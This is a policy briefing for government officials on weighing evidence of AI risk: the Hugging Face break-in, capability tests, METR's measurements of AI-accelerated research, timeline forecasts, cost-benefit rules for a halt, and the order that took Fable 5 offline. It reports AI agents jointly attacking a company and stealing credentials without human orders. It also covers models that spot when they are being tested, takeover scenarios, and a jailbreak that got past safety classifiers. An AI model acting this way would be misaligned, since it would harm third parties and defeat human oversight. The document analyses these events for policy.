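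A fair briefing would tell an official that AI agents worked together for days on an attack that no person had ordered, and that the company running them did not notice. It should add that the company had removed some of its usual protections. The incident justifies outside inspection of how companies test their models. It supports a halt less strongly, because an official can reasonably ask whether better monitoring would have been enough.

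### Why a warning shot may change nothing

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher on AI governance, proposed the term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not certain. A warning shot is an event that may or may not cause this change in belief, and a persuasive experiment could cause it without anybody being attacked.

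An incident may fail to change minds partly because it usually has particular causes that the company can fix. Since July OpenAI has isolated its test machines more strictly, and it now requires monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An official may conclude that these changes solved the problem. A second incident at another company, or at OpenAI after the changes, would be much harder to explain away than a more detailed account of the first.

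The amount of harm matters too. Officials who spoke to Nathan and Hyams expected governments to act only after a disaster, and the Hugging Face break-in killed nobody. If the same agents had shut down a hospital, more officials would have been convinced, but people might have died. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. She may be wrong about that, but officials who wait for a clearer warning risk never getting one.

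Officials also have to know that an AI system was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not publicly admit its part until 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. Investigators could match the two companies' records because both had kept them and were willing to talk. A criminal group or a hostile state using AI agents would be unlikely to help investigators.

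The network outages of November 2026 are a poor example to take to an official, because anyone who blamed AI for them would have to contradict Clayton's statement that there was no cyberattack, and would need records from the affected networks to do so.

### Tests by governments

Officials may trust their own government's experts more than a company or a campaign group. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. The network had no active defenders, and AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

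A test like this shows what a model can do under stated conditions. The usual objection, often a good one, is that the conditions were artificial. OpenAI's hundredfold difference shows how much can depend on the instructions and software around a model. A government testing for unauthorised actions should therefore run the same model with and without its normal safeguards, and report both results. The results without safeguards still matter because someone who steals a model, or an employee with privileged access, may not face those safeguards.

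Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in a METR research note of 16 November 2026, had AI agents examine 19 tests for misalignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Officials learn little about how a model would behave in real work from seeing it behave well in an obvious test, and a sceptic can dismiss bad behaviour as playing along with a contrived story. Testers can answer both objections better by using realistic tasks and checking the results against records of ordinary use.

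### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is meant to show how fast AI is improving, which tests of single models do not. METR collects software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and has a model attempt them. It then fits a curve to find the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years.

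The measure has become unreliable for the best models because they can solve too many of the hardest tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs some tasks a model cannot do to find the upper limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from roughly 5 hours to more than 60. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 17 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55. An official who sees only the dots on the graph would think the estimates were much more precise than they are.

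The test set contains few tasks this long. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The length of task a model can handle also depends heavily on the success rate required. Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks half the time, but it succeeded four times out of five only on tasks of about 70 minutes. Employers and attackers may both need the higher rate.

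Some criticisms go beyond the top of the graph. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to reveal much about real work. For instance, a computer can mark all of them, and none requires the model to deal with other agents. He also thinks METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles. METR had already acknowledged much of the problem with the tasks.

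Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. The length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's graph predicted, and real work was messier than the tests. These figures are the best reply to anyone who uses METR's curve to predict a date for superintelligence, though they don't show that progress has stopped.

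Other measures make the general trend harder to dismiss. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, fitted different curves to past results on four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An official should put more weight on this agreement than on any single horizon. It shows that models are improving quickly, but not that they can do a particular dangerous thing.

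### AI doing AI research

The most worrying recent measurements concern AI research itself. Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI dramatically accelerates its work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for this. Anthropic must observe or expect its models improving at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause.

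In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached this point, but that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research work under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. A sceptic could reply that Claude had taken over much more of the work without the pace of progress doubling.

That reply soon became much weaker. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its conclusions on 5 November. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic had put the August speed-up at "less than a factor of 2", but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a share prospectus published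 that week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that the company's latest filing says it has now met it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

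The philosopher Toby Ord has a good objection to the index figure. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a run like that often produces a single jump in ability. That jump makes a line fitted through the scores steeper, even if progress then returns to its old pace. Allowing for this, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replies that METR relied more on evidence the public cannot see. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. However, Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so the company may partly have been catching up.

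Staff impressions are much weaker evidence. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). If they are right about their own tasks, most of that gain does not carry over to the company's overall pace, perhaps because people still have to wait for experiments to run.

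They may also be wrong. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had saved them time. The tools have improved greatly since then, but when METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the value AI added to their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

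The redactions are a bigger problem for an official. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. He may be right, but without them a sceptical official has to trust METR's judgement.

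There is some reason to trust METR. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case, so it does not simply approve what Anthropic gives it. Officials could also ask for the missing pages. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says he wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

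METR found no bottleneck in compute, data or ideas that was likely to stop further acceleration over the next year. But it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times as new information came in. A sceptic can therefore still expect a shortage of chips to limit the pace, though METR's finding is evidence against this.

Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that its models' abilities might grow faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. A company can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so the warning carries more weight than a remark in an interview. But lawyers usually put every risk they can think of into a prospectus, so an official should not treat it as a forecast.

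### The trial in a biology laboratory

Some good evidence points the other way. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They gave 153 novices tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and one group could also use AI models. About 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many people had expected AI to help novices much more, because models had scored highly on written biology tests.

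Campaigners should tell officials about this trial before a sceptic does. Its result applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and does not show how much a trained biologist could gain from a model released a year later. The result is also less decisive than it looks, because the percentages represent only about four people who finished in one group and five in the other. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range that ran from a small disadvantage to a large benefit. A larger trial with current models would be far more useful to an official than another written test.

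### What to give an official

Raw records are often the most valuable evidence a private actor can give officials. For an incident, these include the agents' complete transcripts, their instructions, the times of their actions and details of the safeguards that were running. Officials need to see the agents' failures and refusals as well as their worst behaviour. OpenAI gave its outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which let them correct their early impressions over three visits. If the records contain instructions for an attack, the private actor can give them to a security agency and publish only a description of the outcome.

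A campaigner who has run an experiment should hand over the test so that government staff can repeat it, vary the safeguards and see how often the result occurs. The campaigner should also tell them how many attempts were made, since a striking result in one run out of a thousand means something different from the same result in half of them. For claims about productivity, comparisons between randomly assigned groups are better evidence than opinions. In a pilot of this kind published on 30 November, METR randomly assigned researchers to one of two Claude models and gave them all the same programming task.

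An independent evaluator should confirm the most serious claims. The Decoder reports that METR thinks the evaluator should establish several things after an incident, including whether the agents deceived people, whether training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. If the alleged danger is closer, the evaluator can publish a few basic facts first, as happened after the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluator should also say who paid for the work, who chose the questions and what the company removed.

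Predictions help an official judge the people giving the warnings, if those people write their predictions down before the results arrive. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong. An official can learn more from that than from someone who claims to have always been right. Ord's objection could also be turned into a prediction. If Anthropic's next few models improve at the old pace, the jump from Mythos probably explains much of the apparent acceleration. If they keep improving at the faster pace, the objection becomes much weaker. Before Anthropic releases the models, both sides could agree on which scores would count.

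The table sets out the main kinds of evidence with the reply an official is likely to hear.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Usual rebuttal | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents can jointly attack a real company without human orders | OpenAI ran a bad test with safeguards off | Similar behaviour in ordinary use, or after the repairs |
| Government cyber tests | A model can carry out a long attack under stated conditions | The network was artificial and had no defenders | Tests on defended networks, with and without safeguards |
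| METR's time horizons | Models complete longer software tasks than they used to | The tasks are unrealistic and the top values very uncertain | More long tasks with human timings, checked against workplace data |
| METR's findings on Anthropic | Progress on measurable tasks has probably sped up, largely because of AI | One large training run explains much of it, and Anthropic redacted key evidence | Scores from the next models, and access to the full report for officials |
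| Staff reports of productivity | Employees believe AI helps them greatly | People misjudge how much time they save | Randomised comparisons on the same task |
| Biology trial (contrary evidence) | Models from mid-2025 gave novices no clear advantage | The models are old and very few people finished | A larger trial with current models and more skilled participants |

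## Deciding when forecasts disagree

An official who accepts that AI is speeding up AI research still has to judge how much time is left, and published forecasts differ by more than 20 years. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton said lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. Three months earlier, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that experts gave artificial general intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2050, while superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave it an even chance by 2047.

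### Different events, different dates

Hinton was giving lawmakers a deadline for putting safeguards in place before superintelligence arrives. NDTV Profit quotes him saying that many researchers now expect superintelligence in "only a few years", whereas people once spoke of 30 or 50. A one-year deadline is compatible with a danger three or four years away, because passing laws and hiring agency staff take time.

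The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts milestones inside AI companies. It defines an automated coder as an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

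In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 10 November after METR's report on Anthropic, forecast that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 and put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development very much. Until August the group had not made this assumption clear, and its members had not all assumed the same thing.

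Hinton was more cautious about dates in a paper he published on 28 September with Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and 18 others. The paper is about an "intelligence explosion", which the summary in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* defines as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that the paper cites tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

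Their argument depends on r, the return to research effort. If AI does all the research, each doubling of the AI researchers' ability takes less time than the one before when r is above 1, and more time when r is below 1. According to a Chinese news report, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, the paper's central estimates of r are about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If companies fully automated the work and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast in about 18 months.

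That calculation begins only once AI does all the research, so it doesn't help an official who wants to know when that will be. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the researchers who made the calculation also accept that limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025, notes that some observers see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Machine learning researchers as a group have taken the idea more seriously. The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* cites a 2023 survey in which 53 per cent of them thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely, without judging when it would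 happen. The survey defined an explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times as fast in under five years, once AI had automated most research.

Forecasts of "general AI" can refer to events years apart. On 26 July 2026 about 1,800 users of the forecasting site Metaculus collectively expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028, while about 1,900 expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The second question has harder tests, including a robot that can assemble a model car. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 50 per cent chance by 2034. It gives only a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years after that, because employers and regulators move slowly. Two people who each quoted only one of these forecasts would seem to disagree by a decade.

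| Forecaster | Event | Date or chance | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Last chance for lawmakers to act | About a year | September 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 | April 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
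| Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others | AI carries out months-long research projects | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations | September 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 | April and May 2026 |

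Different definitions explain much of the spread in the table, but not the gap between AI Futures and the Forecasting Research Institute. AI Futures gives roughly even odds that a top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028, and that standard is at least as high as the institute's demanding definition of AGI. The institute's experts give an 80 per cent chance that most of their panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Their median of 2050 applies only if that happens, so it implies a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. They answered before the Hugging Face break-in and METR's report, and AI Futures doesn't account for deliberate slowdowns. These differences probably explain a few years of the gap, and the rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

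None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for a catastrophe. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates several events that people conflate when they discuss timelines, including AI taking over AI research, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. Officials mostly need to know about the point of no return, which may pass unnoticed. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned in November of a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks it realistic but unlikely that people will lose control of the future that year.

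### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Vice President Vance mentioned it in an interview that May. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. He adds that more detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written.

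By January 2026 the team had moved its dates later. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, citing The Guardian, reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and gave 2034 as its date for superintelligence. Others had also moved their dates later during 2025 as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. In April the team moved its dates earlier because programming agents had improved faster than it expected, and in November it moved them much earlier still. An official who set policy by the team's median would have treated the threat as less urgent in January and more urgent again by the end of the year.

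The AI Futures Project also grades its own forecasts, and in August 2026 it estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* was right that automated coding would be the main development of early 2026, and nearly right that Chinese developers would be about six months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted, and the leading companies' security was worse than the team had expected. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI.

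Other forecasts turned out too slow. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given that less than a 4 per cent chance. METR's own staff had not expected much acceleration either, according to thezvi. Ajeya Cotra predicted in mid-January what AI would do in 2026, and by early March her forecast for METR's time horizon was clearly too low. According to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she later decided that her prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had also failed, but when she checked, the case was less clear than she had assumed. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

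A small change in the inputs can move a forecast by years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The method takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo's best guesses were that the current speed-up was 2, that the remainder would double every five months, and that a company would no longer need human programmers once the speed-up reached 20. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. But Kokotajlo also thought the current speed-up might be as low as 1.04. In that case the remainder would need nearly nine doublings, and the date would move to spring 2030.

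The group's methods tend to agree, but this is only somewhat reassuring, because the same few people chose the inputs and concede that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Most of the November methods also depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that its estimate could be too high, because the index it used covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Toby Ord's lower figure of 1.4 is right, much of the reason for the November change disappears.

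Forecasters have erred in both directions, so an official can't correct a forecast just by adding or subtracting a few years. When recent forecasts of AI capabilities have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason to take 2027 seriously but not to treat it as settled.

### A rule for acting without agreement

An official doesn't need an exact probability to make a decision, only to know whether it is high enough to justify the measure on offer. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if the government does nothing, e the share of that chance that the measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. The simplest rule is to act if

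p × e × L > C

Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies acting, C / (e × L). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a halt would cost $0.5 trillion, a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion (somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year), and the halt would remove a tenth of the risk. The threshold is then 0.5 / (0.1 × 100), or 5 per cent. If the halt would remove only a hundredth of the risk, perhaps because other countries carry on, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

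Public argument is mostly about p, but e matters just as much. Two officials who both put p at 20 per cent will vote differently if one thinks a halt removes a tenth of the risk and the other thinks it removes a hundredth. More evidence of danger would not settle their disagreement, though a better plan for the halt might. Mike Johnson's objection that a moratorium would hand the lead to China is a claim about e and C. If he thinks a Chinese lead would make a catastrophe more likely, his estimate of e could be negative, in which case no value of p would justify the measure.

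Ryan Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at about 45 per cent with today's level of effort and 19 per cent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown, which implies an e of about 0.58. Such an agreement would cost far more than $0.5 trillion, but even at $5 trillion the threshold would be below 9 per cent with the same L. An expensive measure can therefore be easier to justify than a cheap one if it reduces the risk by much more.

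The rule gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar, and it assigns a single dollar value to harm that might include everyone's death. An official who thinks $100 trillion is far too low can raise L, which lowers the threshold in proportion.

### What preparation is worth

Preparation, such as passing the necessary laws and listing the relevant data centres, makes a halt more likely to succeed if someone orders one. With p at 5 per cent and the other figures unchanged, a successful halt avoids an expected loss of $0.5 trillion. Raising its chance of success by 40 percentage points, say from 20 to 60 per cent, is therefore worth about $0.2 trillion.

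That figure counts only the harm avoided. At 5 per cent, the halt costs exactly as much as it saves, so a government certain to order one would gain nothing overall by preparing for it. Preparation is worthwhile because officials can wait and order the halt only if the evidence points to greater danger.

Much of the preparation would be useful even if nobody ever ordered a halt. The September paper calls for auditors inside frontier companies, compulsory reporting on how much AI research is automated, and emergency plans for large cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. It also recommends that governments develop verification tools before negotiating an agreement that would need them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people can't always leave such problems to later AI systems, even if those systems may soon plan better than officials can today. This is clearly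 true of a halt, because a government would need to know how to stop those systems before they were built.

### When to wait

Officials who are unsure often want more evidence first, and sometimes they are right. Suppose p is 10 per cent, but a year of testing would show whether it is really 25 per cent or close to zero. The 25 per cent result must have a 40 per cent chance for the average to be 10. With the same C, L and e, a halt today avoids an expected loss of $1 trillion and costs $0.5 trillion, a gain of $0.5 trillion. If the government waits and testing shows 25 per cent, a halt avoids an expected loss of $2.5 trillion, a gain of $2 trillion after costs. A 40 per cent chance of that gain is worth $0.8 trillion. Waiting is better because it gives the government a 60 per cent chance of not paying for a halt it didn't need.

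This assumes that no catastrophe happens during the year and that a halt would work just as well at the end of it. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it would still work, waiting is worth $0.4 trillion, so the government should act now. The break-even point is about 63 per cent. A government can lose the option to halt if, for example, a developer publishes its model or a foreign state steals it. The September paper warns that this could happen quickly, and that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

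Preparation can change the better choice from halting now to waiting. If it raises the chance that a later halt would work from 40 to 80 per cent, the value of waiting in this example rises from $0.32 trillion to $0.64 trillion, which is more than the government would gain by halting today. Sceptics who think a halt now would be a mistake therefore have good reason to fund preparation, because it makes waiting much safer.

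Waiting also helps only if it produces evidence that could change the decision. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow the uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. It answered that on average the data should, but that the uncertainty could easily grow, because if progress looked slow, the likely dates would spread over more years. A particular investigation is a better reason to wait. METR needed only 11 weeks at Anthropic to change several forecasters' minds, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic promised its own analysis within weeks of METR's. An official who wants to wait should be able to say what result they are waiting for, when it will arrive and what they will do about it.

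### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the use of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a risk. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and nobody agrees on which past events resemble one. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes using physics, but no comparable theory of AI exists. The third is to rely on forecasters' judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor think amounts to putting numbers on guesses.

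Good forecasters have earned their reputations on elections, wars and economic figures, where there are many questions to score and outcomes are known within months. Nobody can check whether the same skill carries over to a unique event decades away. The usual scoring rules also barely penalise exaggerating a small risk. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a forecaster who gives 1 per cent to an event that never happens loses 0.0001 points. Another who gives 0.01 per cent loses almost nothing, so the score barely separates them, even though their forecasts differ a hundredfold on a question that might decide a national policy.

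The published estimates differ greatly. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the superforecasters' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. Greenblatt's estimate of 45 per cent is for a takeover, a somewhat different event, but it is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds that a government that restricts what people may do should justify this with reasons citizens can examine, and that one person's hunch about extinction isn't such a reason.

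Defenders of the estimates reply, correctly, that officials can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state it. A government that rejects the halt in the example is behaving as if p were below 5 per cent. But the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so an official who relies on them can justify either decision by choosing a forecaster.

The estimates are more useful when every plausible figure leads to the same decision. Suppose later evidence could raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38 per cent to 25 per cent. That evidence would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of appearing, and if it did, a halt would gain $2 trillion after costs. On these assumptions, preparation that raises the chance of a successful halt by 40 percentage points is worth about $12 billion. The superforecasters' figure covers the rest of the century, but even a tenth of that sum would pay for many inspectors.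 With higher estimates, preparation is worth far more. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, so their main disagreement with people who are more alarmed is over costly restrictions.

The rule also has a problem with very large losses. If L includes all the people who might ever live, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction could seem to justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises Blaise Pascal an astronomical reward for handing over his wallet. Pascal can't rule out that the mugger is telling the truth, and the reward is so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs losing the wallet. An opponent of a halt can make the same kind of argument, because nobody can prove that a halt has no chance of starting a nuclear war or delaying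 a medicine that would have stopped a terrible plague.

Most people giving warnings aren't making this argument. They claim probabilities of several per cent or more, and in the worked example the threshold was 5 per cent with a loss of about a year's economic output. Governments already spend to reduce much smaller risks, such as accidents at nuclear power stations. But engineers can estimate those risks from the failure rates of pumps and valves, so the comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor as much as their critics. A sensible official could set a limit on L and ignore any probability whose only support is that nobody can rule it out, and would then have to look at evidence such as METR's measurements, which can at least be shown to be wrong.

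### Commitments with triggers

People who disagree about p may still agree on what to do if they see a particular result. They can agree in advance to a commitment with a trigger, under which the government or the company takes a stated measure if an independent evaluator finds that result.

A sceptic who puts p at 1 per cent would refuse to halt today, because a halt would cost $0.5 trillion and avoid an expected loss of only $0.1 trillion. But suppose the sceptic accepts that a certain test result would mean p is really 25 per cent, and sees a 4 per cent chance of that result. Halting only if the result appears has an expected cost of $0.02 trillion and still avoids the expected loss of $0.1 trillion. Someone who puts p at 20 per cent sees an 80 per cent chance of the same result. That person would rather halt immediately unless a later halt is almost certain to work, but if sceptics can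 block an immediate halt, an agreement to halt after the result is much better than nothing. Both can sign such an agreement because each expects to be right about whether the result will appear.

People with different forecasts do have to agree on what the result would mean, which may be difficult. A sceptic who thinks a shortage of chips will limit progress won't accept a trigger that depends on how much code AI writes. Sceptics' replies to existing evidence can suggest triggers they would accept. For example, someone unimpressed by an attack on an undefended network can say in advance what they would conclude from a successful attack on a defended one.

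A trigger also has to come early enough to leave time for the response, and the people applying it have to be able to measure it. Anthropic promised to strengthen security once AI doubles the pace of its progress, but METR's estimate of the speed-up was close to 2 and very uncertain, so people could dispute whether that single threshold had been reached. A series of thresholds would work better. For example, a speed-up of 1.5 could require closer inspection, and a higher figure could require a halt unless the company shows that it can control its models.

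Mowshowitz wants a plan that can cope with superintelligence in 2027 but doesn't fail if progress takes longer, and triggers meet both requirements. If the experts who gave 2050 are right, the government pays for some measurement and seldom does anything more. If AI Futures is right, the measures could begin in 2027 without a new debate about whether the danger exists. Some bills before Congress already contain such triggers.

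The evaluator would need regular figures from inside the companies, because the most capable models may spend months there before the public hears of them. The September paper lists several figures that companies should report, including the pace of progress and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. A company that expects to cross the line has a reason to send its figures late or incomplete. The commitment should therefore set a deadline for them, and the measure should take effect if the company misses it.

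## Powers governments already have to stop an AI system

An agreed trigger is useful only if someone has the legal authority to act on it. In June 2026 the United States had no law written specifically to stop an AI model, but its government took two models out of use about a day after officials heard of a problem.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

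On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report showing that its researchers had bypassed some of those safeguards, which is known as a jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took part in an emergency meeting. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

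Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, without explaining the threat. Politico, however, reported that officials had asked the company to do it within 24 hours. Anthropic refused, and at 5.21 pm it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. By about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable.

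Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. It did not restrict American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

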